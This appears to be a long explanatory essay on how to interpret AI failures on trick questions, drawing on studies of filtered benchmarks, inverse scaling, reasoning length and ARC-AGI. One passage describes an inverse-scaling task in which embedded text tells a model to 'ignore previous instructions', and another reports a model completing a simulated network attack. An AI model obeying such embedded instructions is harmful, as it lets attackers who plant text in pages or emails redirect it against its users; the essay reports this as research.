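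"Meaningless" is too strong a word for high scores on a filtered test. If a model that wasn't used for the filtering got 95%, it could evidently answer those questions, regardless of why the filter model failed them. Bowman's objection applies to low scores, which may result solely from how the questions were selected.

He thinks underclaiming does harm even when researchers mean it as a correction to hype, which he also considers a serious problem. If a company can see that its system works well, it will stop trusting researchers who call the system incapable. It may then ignore the same researchers when they warn, correctly, that the system is biased against some groups. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of more capable systems, because people who underestimate existing models will not anticipate what later ones can do.

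Bowman also co-wrote both the paper with Dahl and the study of filtered tests by Phang and colleagues, so the three works are not independent judgements. But the arithmetic in the two examples is correct no matter who makes the argument.

He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives most of this information in its text, but none of it in the headline. The article names the models behind the low scores of early 2025 and explains that the exam's makers rejected any question that AI could answer. It also reports that the top score had already risen to 38.3%, compared with 8.0% for o1 when the exam came out.

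### Failures that people share

People also select for failures without designing a test, through what they choose to share. Hardly anyone posts a screenshot of a chatbot adding up a restaurant bill correctly, but a ridiculous mistake can reach millions of people.

Suppose people ask chatbots 10 million easy questions a day and 99.9% of the answers are right, which leaves 10,000 wrong answers. If users post 1% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, 100 new failures appear online every day. Someone who sees a few of them can't tell whether the chatbots fail once in a thousand questions or once in ten, because the posts don't include how many questions people asked.

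The car wash question became famous because models failed it, and nobody knows how many similar questions people tried without finding anything worth posting. Its fame is therefore not evidence of how common such failures are. The failure is still real, and later tests confirmed that many models made it repeatedly.

Companies, by contrast, select for successes when they choose which demonstrations to publish. Someone who sees only the best demonstrations and the worst mistakes still doesn't know how a model usually performs.

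Bowman points out that developers are likely to deliberately reproduce a model's successes in the next generation and try to avoid repeating its failures. A screenshot of a mistake can therefore keep circulating as an example of what AI cannot do long after newer models have stopped making it.

### When selection does no harm

Questions chosen because a model fails them can still show that a weakness exists. The model mislabelled the statement about the goose, however many others it labelled correctly. Such failures can also help developers improve a model. BERT's score on the first-round test of Adversarial NLI rose from 0% to 44.2% after it was trained on material from that round.

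To show that a weakness is general, researchers need new questions of the same kind, and must keep them whether or not a model fails them. Lin and colleagues partly did this with the 380 questions they did not try on GPT-3, although they had already learned what tended to fool it.

Lin and colleagues also ran three checks on whether the failures came from misconceptions or from odd wording. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, and the largest models did well on the changed questions. When they paraphrased the original questions, scores barely changed. Models from another family, not used in the filtering, showed a similar pattern of failures. These checks are good evidence that the models of 2021 tended to repeat popular misconceptions. The 58% is still not an estimate of how often a model would be truthful in everyday use, and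 Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the real figure could be higher or lower.

Li and colleagues' hidden-constraint questions are better suited to estimating a failure rate, because they selected scenarios by whether people agreed on them, before any model had answered. The choice of topic was not neutral, however, since the car wash question was already famous for defeating models. Their results therefore describe how models handle hidden constraints, not how often models fail at common sense in general.

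The table shows which claims survive when the evidence comes from questions that a model failed.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The model gave a wrong answer | Yes, if the official answer is right |
| The model has a recurring weakness | Yes, if it fails again when asked several more times |
| One model is better than another | Only if neither of them, nor a close relative, was the filter |
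| The model has improved since the selection | Only if the old version still fails when asked again |
| The model fails a certain share of such questions | No, this requires fresh, unfiltered questions |
| People do much better than models | No, this requires giving both the same unfiltered questions |

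## Do these failures predict failures in ordinary work?

A bookkeeper who can't add 20 and 30 will probably get a tax return wrong. People often judge each other this way, and it usually works, because hard tasks build on easier ones and people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean these correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has.

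If people expect a model to give bad advice about contracts and budgets because it fails the car wash question, they are assuming that models' abilities are linked in the same way.

### What people conclude from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make this inference. In an online survey, participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that included school subjects, law and puzzles meant to be hard for models.

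Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television comedy doesn't usually conclude anything about its arithmetic. So the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's minds and trained the small language model BERT to predict which pairs would.

AUROC, the measure of success here, is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen pair that changed people's minds than to a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. BERT scored 0.81, while a predictor that knew only whether the model's first answer was right scored 0.60. People's generalisations therefore depend predictably on what the questions are about.

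Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a person would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a model's right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly change how well people expect it to do on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would change their expectations. People who see a chatbot fail the car wash question and conclude that it can't do serious work are reasoning in the same way.

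To find out whether such expectations are accurate, Vafa and colleagues compared them with the real answers of eight models. Let b be a person's estimate that the model will answer correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where α sets how much misplaced trust costs. A person facing that cost should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers rescaled the average so that it always lies between 0 and 1.

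| Model | Use it if at least 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes carried a small penalty and worst when they carried a very large one. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence. The differences in the last column are tiny, though, and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may explain the ranking.

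The size of those scores is more revealing. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong. A score near 0.38 means that people would still have given it roughly a 60% chance of being right on those questions, and the same goes for every model in the table. (The estimates of b came from BERT, and many of the random pairs were on unrelated subjects, so people often had little to go on.)

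Inaccurate expectations matter because people rely on them to decide what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it is always right. Another user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and gives it all three kinds of work. If these come up equally often, the second model is wrong a third of the time, although it is at least as good as the first on every question.

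Users can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who saw only the second model's failure in single-variable calculus might never give it the advanced problems it can solve.

### Easy failures beside hard successes

The calculus example is invented, but real models have shown similar unevenness. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from three families, of which GPT-4 was the most advanced. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical changes to texts, such as shortening sessions in a conference timetable. Each question had a difficulty rating, an estimate of the percentage of people who would fail it. Unscrambling "efe" was rated about 18%, "ngiotuq" about 50% and a sixteen-letter anagram about 97%.

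Questions that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too. But the models were not fully reliable even on very easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% on the easiest questions. GPT-4 was an exception on easy science questions, answering almost all of them correctly.

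Difficulty predicts how often a model will succeed across many questions, but a model that misses one easy question won't necessarily miss harder ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues describe models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed when someone typed "Add 3913 and 92". Sometimes the models got the same sum right when it was written as "3913 + 92 =".

A person who has watched a model add two fifty-digit numbers is unlikely to check a four-digit sum. The early models in the study often gave no real answer, so the failure was at least obvious to the user. Later models more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people who checked the answers frequently missed the errors, even on difficult questions.

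In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar examples, which they call anecdotal, from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the pattern still occurred in late 2024, but not how common it was, because the researchers picked them to illustrate the problem.

### One model on two very different tests

TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) reports a journalist's informal test from late April 2026. On the car wash question, OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.5 recommended walking, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok both answered that the car had to be there, though Grok also identified the question as a popular test. GPT-5.5 counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but found only two in "cranberry", which has three.

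In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs. The attack had 32 steps. If every step had the same chance of success, p, and a single failure ended the run, then

p³² = 0.3, so p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.96

This is only an illustration, because a real attacker can retry a step, but it gives an idea of how low a system's error rate must be to complete a sequence of that length. Ten runs leave the true success rate very uncertain (the 95% range is about 7% to 65%), but a few complete runs are enough to show that the model can sometimes finish the whole sequence.

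That result refutes the claim that GPT-5.5 has a general inability to reason. To finish the 32 steps of the attack, the model had to work out what must be true before the next step could succeed, and the car wash question requires the same kind of reasoning.

The successful attacks do not show that GPT-5.5 gives reliable everyday advice. In a simulated network, a command that fails usually produces an error message, and the model can try something else. Someone who asks about a car wash gets one reply, and they may not notice the mistake until they arrive without the car. The model also failed to complete the attack in seven of its ten runs. A company that saw only the three successes would be wrong to assume the model could plan its deliveries without supervision.

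### Do scores on different tests rise together?

One model's results can show that failures on trick questions don't always carry over to other tasks. Models that do worse on trick questions could still tend to do worse on other tasks, but checking this requires comparing many models.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Krakauer found a similar pattern in 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, where all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

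SimpleBench, which includes many questions with traps, seems to fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calculated the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captured the most variation between models, about half of the total. SimpleBench had a weight of 0.27, close to the highest weight of 0.30, which was for a test of graduate-level science. The hardest set of problems in a mathematics benchmark had a weight of 0.19.

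A model's SimpleBench score therefore partly reflects its general level, much as a science score does. The weights probably make the connection look somewhat stronger than it is, because many models had not taken every test and the researchers filled the gaps using scores from similar models. SimpleBench is also an input to Epoch AI's overall capability index, so part of any correlation between the two comes from that overlap.

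Release dates are a bigger problem, because newer models tend to do better than older ones even on unrelated tests. Here are six imaginary models:

| Model | Released | Trick questions | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 20% | 35% |
| B | 2022 | 30% | 25% |
| C | 2024 | 50% | 65% |
| D | 2024 | 60% | 55% |
| E | 2026 | 80% | 95% |
| F | 2026 | 90% | 85% |

The rank correlation across all six models is about 0.83. But within each year, the model that did better on trick questions did worse on office tasks. Someone who used trick-question scores to choose between E and F for office work would pick the worse one. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, and adds that some of them are based on only a few models.

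There is also disagreement about why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the one it calls "deep", a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks. In the one it calls "contingent", the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

If the deep explanation is right, a developer who makes a model better at noticing the hidden constraints in trick questions has probably made it better at contracts too, but if the contingent explanation is right, the developer may have improved nothing else. Epoch AI found a weaker pattern that gives a little evidence for the contingent explanation. Several Claude models did relatively well at using computers to carry out tasks but relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Researchers also disagree about how many abilities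 the scores reflect. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one analysis found three underlying factors and another found only one.

### Predicting one answer at a time

A correlation between total scores helps in comparing models, but a user usually wants to know whether a particular model will handle a particular task. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict this by comparing what the task requires with what the model can do.

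The researchers drew up 18 scales. Some cover reasoning or attention, some cover areas of knowledge, and two cover features that make a task harder in other ways, such as its length. GPT-4o, a language model, used written rules to rate how much each question demanded on each scale, from 0 for none to 5 or more. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The researchers then ran 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, and its abilities on all 18 scales make up its profile.

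Profiles can explain results that look contradictory. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, and 13.3% on a set of Olympiad problems, although the makers of both tests said they measured mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities on the three reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5, well above the levels of 2, 1 and 0 that a typical GSM8K question demands. A typical Olympiad question demands about 4 and sometimes 5. Someone who saw only one of these scores could easily have concluded either that the model could reason or that it couldn't.

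The researchers also trained a predictor for each model, using the ratings of questions the model had already answered, and tested the predictor on questions it had not seen. They compared it with a version of Llama they trained to predict success from the question's text. This table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the prediction used | New questions, same tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
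|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An average score gives the same prediction for every question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that it helps somewhat in choosing between systems. For single answers, though, predictions based on the ratings were much more accurate, even on benchmarks that weren't used to train the predictor.

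Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method is about 88% accurate at predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will answer a question correctly. But GPT-4o answered 71.3% of the study's questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71.3% of the time. The ratings improve on that a good deal, but by less than the 88% figure alone suggests.

The method was also weaker for reasoning models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, reports an AUROC on new benchmarks of 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1. The researchers think there were too few very hard questions to show where the stronger models fail.

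This approach has particular difficulty with trick questions, because its ratings are designed to measure how demanding a question is, and a good trick question makes models fail without being demanding. The car wash question needs no specialist knowledge and almost no calculation, so it would probably get low ratings on most scales, and the method would then predict that models will answer it correctly. The scales for unusual questions and for identifying relevant information might detect some traps.

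### When a small change matters in medicine

It is easier to see how a trick-like weakness could affect real work in medicine, where a wrong answer can harm someone. Leading models already do very well on standard medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% (Grok-4) and 97.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in between. Gemini answered 98.4% of the easy questions and 93.2% of the difficult ones correctly, so difficulty again predicted average success, but it still missed about one easy question in 60.

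Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models' high exam scores come from reasoning about the patient or from familiar patterns in the training text. They replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". A model can then no longer answer correctly by picking the diagnosis that usually goes with the symptoms, and has to reject every diagnosis listed. The models did worse on the changed questions.

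Part of that drop may come from the format. "None of the other answers" is probably harder for people to choose too, because they have to rule out every alternative instead of recognising one good answer. Giving both versions to doctors would show how much of the drop is specific to models. The drop is still a reason for caution, because patients do not arrive with a list of options that is sure to include the right answer.

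In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, another group of researchers altered well-known medical ethics puzzles and found that models could miss the change, as they had with the chameleons. In a standard ethics case, parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child urgently needs, and the usual answer is to seek permission to override them. If the parents in a new case have agreed to the transfusion, a model that repeats the usual answer will recommend needless legal action against them.

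These medical tests are closer to ordinary work than the car wash question is, because the change that misleads the model also occurs naturally. Patients often differ from the textbook case in one important way, just as a contract may follow a standard form except for one clause. If a model fails a trick question because a familiar pattern outweighs a stated fact, we should expect similar failures on tasks like these. A failure caused by how a model receives the letters of a word has no such connection to medicine or law.

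Neither medical study measured how often such mistakes would happen in a clinic, where a doctor could notice a bad answer and ask again. The Japanese results can't show whether the models of late 2025 still had the weakness, because they came from unaltered questions.

### Average success and rare errors

A business that wants a model to sort 10,000 customer emails mainly needs to know how many it will sort correctly. A hospital that wants help with prescriptions also needs to know whether the model will occasionally recommend something dangerous in a confident tone. Evidence about how often a model is right may be of little use for predicting dangerous errors of this kind.

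There is fairly good evidence that a task's difficulty for people, ratings of what it demands and a model's scores on other benchmarks all help predict how often the model will be right. A total score on many trick questions can also help, as a sign of the model's general level, though it probably adds little when scores on other tests are available. A single failure adds almost nothing, as GPT-5.5's results illustrate.

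Rare errors are much harder to predict. On new benchmarks, the probabilities that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues predicted from their ratings were off by about 4 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to tell whether a model will get 50% or 80% of a batch right. But if a model fails only 2% of the time, its failure rate is smaller than the average error in the predictions.

Finding the individual mistakes is harder still. Suppose a model does 1,000 routine tasks and gets 20 of them wrong. A warning system flags 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.75 allows. It will catch 14 of the mistakes and miss six. It will also flag 294 right answers, so fewer than 5% of its warnings will be correct.

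Failures on trick questions provide evidence about rare errors, because they show that a model can be confidently wrong about something that looks too easy to check. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary work or which tasks it will affect. To find out, researchers would have to record the serious mistakes that models released around the same time make in real jobs, then see whether the models that do worst on trick questions also make the most mistakes. None of the studies described here did that.

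A user can run a smaller version of that experiment. A letting agent who uses a model to summarise leases could take a standard lease, change the notice period from two months to two weeks, and see whether the summary changes too. The agent would learn more about the model's reliability with leases from twenty such pairs than from its answer to the car wash question.

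## How long the failures last as models improve

A letting agent who finds that a model overlooks a changed notice period will want to know whether the next version will do the same. Developers release new models every few months, and the best ones now answer many famous trick questions correctly. The weakness may remain, though, because a model can learn the answer to one question without getting better at similar ones.

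### Three outcomes

When newer models pass a question that older ones failed, the improvement may stop at that question or reach much further.

| Outcome | The famous question | Close variants | Fresh questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question fixed | Right | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
| New questions still work | Right | Mostly right | Wrong often enough that testers keep finding failures |
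| Whole kind fixed | Right | Right | Right about as often as people are |

If developers have fixed only the exact question about the car wash, the model will correctly tell the car's owner to drive but will still tell the boat's owner to walk to the repair dock, leaving the boat behind. If they have fixed the whole class of questions with hidden constraints, the model will also point out that the nearby pharmacy can't fill the prescription, and it will handle constraints that nobody has thought of yet.

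Asking the famous question again can't distinguish these outcomes, because the model answers it correctly in all three. Close variants, such as one with a different vehicle, will reveal a narrow fix. To find out whether the model now handles the whole kind of question, testers need questions that nobody had published when it was trained, and they have to keep every question whether or not the model fails it. If the model answered 59 randomly chosen questions of one kind correctly in a row, its failure rate on that kind would be below 5%, by the calculation applied earlier to Opper's results.

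Testers should also remove the trap from some of the questions and give the same set to the older model. Otherwise, they could mistake luck, or a tendency to treat every question as a trick, for progress.

### Strawberry, cranberry and the car wash

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official X account claimed that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry" and answer the car wash question correctly. TechRadar reports that users quickly found a way around the first claim, with one posting a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted only one r in "cranberry". When the TechRadar journalist tried GPT-5.5, it also got "cranberry" and the car wash question wrong, though ChatGPT said it had miscounted when he asked about "cranberry" again.

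The journalist suggested that OpenAI might have coded in a fix for specific cases. Such a fix could produce a right answer on "strawberry" and a wrong one on "cranberry", but chance would often produce the same result. Suppose that GPT-5.5 counted the r's correctly in 70% of attempts at any such word, with no special treatment of "strawberry". Someone who tried each word once would see it pass on "strawberry" and fail on "cranberry" 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Users who got a right answer about "raspberry" also had little reason to post it.

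A narrow fix can also happen without anyone intending it. A model trained on the many web pages about "strawberry" can learn the answer for that word without learning to count letters in other words.

The car wash result doesn't fit well with the idea of a coded answer, because GPT-5.5 should have given the right answer if OpenAI had inserted it. OpenAI may have tested a version or setting that the journalist didn't use, or the model's answers may have varied between attempts. This evidence doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed even this exact question.

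The tester could have run a better test in an afternoon by asking both the new model and the previous one about "strawberry" and 50 other words of similar length, ten times each. If only "strawberry" had improved greatly, that would have been strong evidence of a narrow fix, whatever its cause.

### Alexander's count and Marcus's reply

People have argued about what such repairs mean since well before the car wash question. In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of easy prompts that GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, got wrong. For example, GPT-2 answered that two trophies on a table plus one more made five. Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, gave nine of these prompts to the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 at the time. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked it. He also tried six of the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed when Marcus and Ernest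 Davis tested it, including the one about grape juice, and the newer version scored four and a half out of six.

Alexander thought some of the remaining errors were the fault of the prompts. One prompt was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which the model completed with "Spanish". Marcus wanted "English", since Trenton is in New Jersey. But Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English, so someone who mentions a language is probably talking about another one. When Alexander rephrased the prompt to ask about a person's most likely first language, the model answered "English".

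Alexander concluded that the next model tended to get each of Marcus's examples right within a year or two. He argued that none of the examples showed something the models would always lack. He didn't claim that Marcus was wrong about intelligence; a chatbot from the 1960s could have been fixed repeatedly and still had nothing like a human mind.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that many of the examples no longer caused failures but argued that the general problems remained. He and Davis had sorted their examples into types, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he thought that GPT-3's successors had solved none of them. Davis had just found a new failure on his first try with the latest version. He wrote that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and told the model to think step by step. Its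 answer was nine months, on the reasoning that a new cow takes that long to be born.

Davis also pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could see repairs but not new mistakes. Suppose two versions of a model each answer 100 of 150 prompts correctly, but the new one corrects 20 of the old one's mistakes and makes 20 new ones. Someone who retests only the 50 prompts that the old version failed will count 20 repairs and conclude that the model has improved. When Davis ran the full set of about 150 prompts from 2020, he found fewer absurd answers and some repairs, but also some new mistakes, and a smaller overall improvement than Alexander's six prompts suggested.

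The original prompts were biased in the other direction. Before testing GPT-3, Marcus and Davis tried their prompts on a game that used a version of it and dropped those that the game answered sensibly, so their list does not measure how often GPT-3 failed.

To check for a narrow fix, Alexander also tried his own examples similar to the prompts from Marcus's first list, and he was satisfied that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's answers. That is some evidence against the first outcome in the table. Davis's cow example is evidence that the whole kind of question hasn't been fixed. That leaves the outcome in between, where models improve on a kind of question but people can still write new ones that fool them.

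Both men more or less agreed on this. Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting full access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. They disagreed about what the failures meant. Marcus thought they showed that the models had no working picture of the world, which more text would not supply. Alexander thought that such a picture might develop gradually out of simpler pattern recognition as models grew, as he believes it does in children. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. (One child's score can't support much, but it does make the point that failing these questions is compatible with growing up to pass them.)

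Marcus's bet would also have been a poor way to measure progress. If a tester tries 300 prompts in a day, a model that fails one in three will produce 100 failures, and a model that fails one in thirty will produce ten. The tester can claim to have found many failures in both, although the second model fails a tenth as often. Marcus expected GPT-4 to make fewer glaring errors per attempt. To show whether a weakness is disappearing, testers need to publish the number of attempts along with the failures.

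Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He suggested outperforming a ten-year-old as one possible standard.

### Questions on which larger models did worse

Alexander assumes that later models do better because they are larger and train on more text. But on some questions, larger models trained on more text did worse. Researchers call this inverse scaling, where "scale" means a model's size and the amount of text and computation used to train it.

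In the 2021 paper TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues found that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. A model that is better at predicting web text is also better at reproducing the popular misconceptions in it. The researchers suggested that further training with an aim other than predicting web text would improve truthfulness more than increasing model size alone.

A public contest then offered prizes for other examples. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that 11 of the 99 submissions won. The organisers tested the entries on several families of models, including some that contestants had no access to, so that a task couldn't win just because of one family's quirks. They also checked samples of the questions with people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

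| Task | Example | Answer that misled larger models | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | "fonder" | Worse than guessing |
| Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | "No" | Almost perfect |
| Hindsight Neglect | David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He won. Was he right to play? | "Yes" | 100% |
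| Into the Unknown | Eric had all the ingredients for fish tacos but grilled the fish. Which new fact would help explain why? | A fact the story already contains | Good |

McKenzie and colleagues identify four likely causes. A model may repeat a memorised phrase instead of following its instructions, as in Memo Trap. It may imitate common human mistakes, which is their explanation for Modus Tollens. Worked examples in the prompt may be correct but misleading, as in Hindsight Neglect, where every sensible bet in the examples had also paid off. Finally, the real task may contain an easier one that the model does instead.

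One winning task shows how the last of these works. The model must choose whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or *not* a type of pigeon. Small models can't handle the multiple-choice format, so they guess and get about half right. Larger ones are able to link beagles to dogs but overlook the "not", so they choose "dog" and score below 50%. A still larger model might take the "not" into account and score far above 50%, which would make the earlier decline a stage on the way to the right answer.

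In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested this possibility with Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell as the models grew and then rose again. On one it rose throughout, and on four it kept falling. When the researchers added one worked example to the prompt, performance no longer fell steadily on any of those four.

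The reversal was often incomplete. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the largest PaLM frequently did no better than the smallest, and that on some tasks the best model was close to guessing. McKenzie and colleagues object that on three of the six "U-shaped" tasks, including Memo Trap, large versions of PaLM still did worse than small ones. If a curve has turned upwards, the next model will probably do better, but the current one may still not have solved the task.

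The right answer to every question in the Modus Tollens set is "yes", so a small model that always answers "yes" scores 100% without following the argument. The larger models' scores fell from near 100% to near 0%, but this may have been a change from one habitual answer to the other rather than a loss of ability. For the same reason, GPT-4's near-perfect score doesn't prove that it could do the logic. Paired questions, half of them with the answer "no", would have shown whether the models were following the argument.

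Performance can also improve with model size and then decline. In another winning task, the model has to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. One of the sentences tells it to ignore previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. The smallest models couldn't do the task. Somewhat larger ones learned to copy, but the largest did worse again as they became more likely to follow the instructions in the sentence. This failure matters outside tests because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that a model is reading.

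Contestants found 11 tasks on which larger models did worse, but they had gone looking for such tasks, so the results don't measure how common these failures are. They are evidence that improvement on most questions from one model to the next doesn't guarantee improvement on a particular question. Wei's team showed that a decline from one model to the next need not continue. The organisers awarded none of the larger prizes, partly because many entries lacked convincing evidence that the failures would matter in the real world.

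### When longer reasoning hurts

Most of the models in the contest answered straight away. Writing out intermediate steps first helps with many trick questions, but not all. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model does worse the longer it reasons.

Their simplest questions start with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. One to five irrelevant passages, such as statements about probability or pieces of computer code, separate the two parts. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered without reasoning. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with the mathematical passages and about 80% with the code. Its reasoning included the simple answer but then returned to the distractions, with attempts to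 use every number in the prompt.

The researchers also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One version mentions a room of people and a 50.7% chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models tried to solve the birthday paradox, a well-known probability problem, instead of answering "one". OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant passages, apparently because the passages made the paradox harder to recognise. This fits the experiments with altered puzzles.

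A third task, predicting students' grades from facts about their lives, was closer to ordinary work. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, but when Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were plausible but weak predictors. Giving the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this error.

Whether the extra reasoning *caused* the errors is harder to establish. In one version of the experiment, the researchers let each model answer every question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the counting questions with five mathematical distractions was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. But a model may write more because it is already confused, just as a student who has lost the thread of a proof fills more pages. In the other version, the researchers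 told the models how much to reason. Claude Opus 4 still got worse, which is much better evidence that length was to blame, while DeepSeek-R1's steep fall disappeared. (Even this version has a weakness, since an instruction to think very hard may suggest that the question is difficult.)

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, and hardly any on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling contest. They had to design new questions to produce it. Making a model reason for longer will therefore help it answer many trick questions correctly, but may make it fail a few others more often. They tested models from early and mid-2025, so their figures don't describe the models of late 2026.

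### Chollet's criterion

It is hard to say when a weakness has gone if people can always write another trick question. Machines meet François Chollet's criterion for general intelligence only when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

Chollet's criterion has an advantage over any single benchmark, because a developer can't meet it by training on famous questions. It also explains why critics may reasonably move on to new examples after a model passes the old ones. Alexander described this as a cycle of objections, but under Chollet's criterion the test is whether new examples become harder to find.

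Chollet's criterion is difficult to apply because nobody can confirm that no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for machines, only that a search has failed to find any. A task can also fit that description for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. For example, a model that reads tokens might go on miscounting letters long after it had overtaken people at everything they consider important. A design choice about its input would then keep it from counting as AGI under Chollet's criterion. Most people would probably want to exclude such cases, but then they have to agree on which failures count.

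Chollet also created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which apply the criterion. The first version consists of visual puzzles that a person can solve without special knowledge. In remarks quoted on Willison's weblog, Chollet says that failing it signifies "a near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations". On the harder second version, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in spring 2025, while people averaged 60%, according to a forum post from the time, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

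### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The third version came out in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games before launch and that people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has recorded these top scores for general-purpose models:

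| Month in 2026 | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
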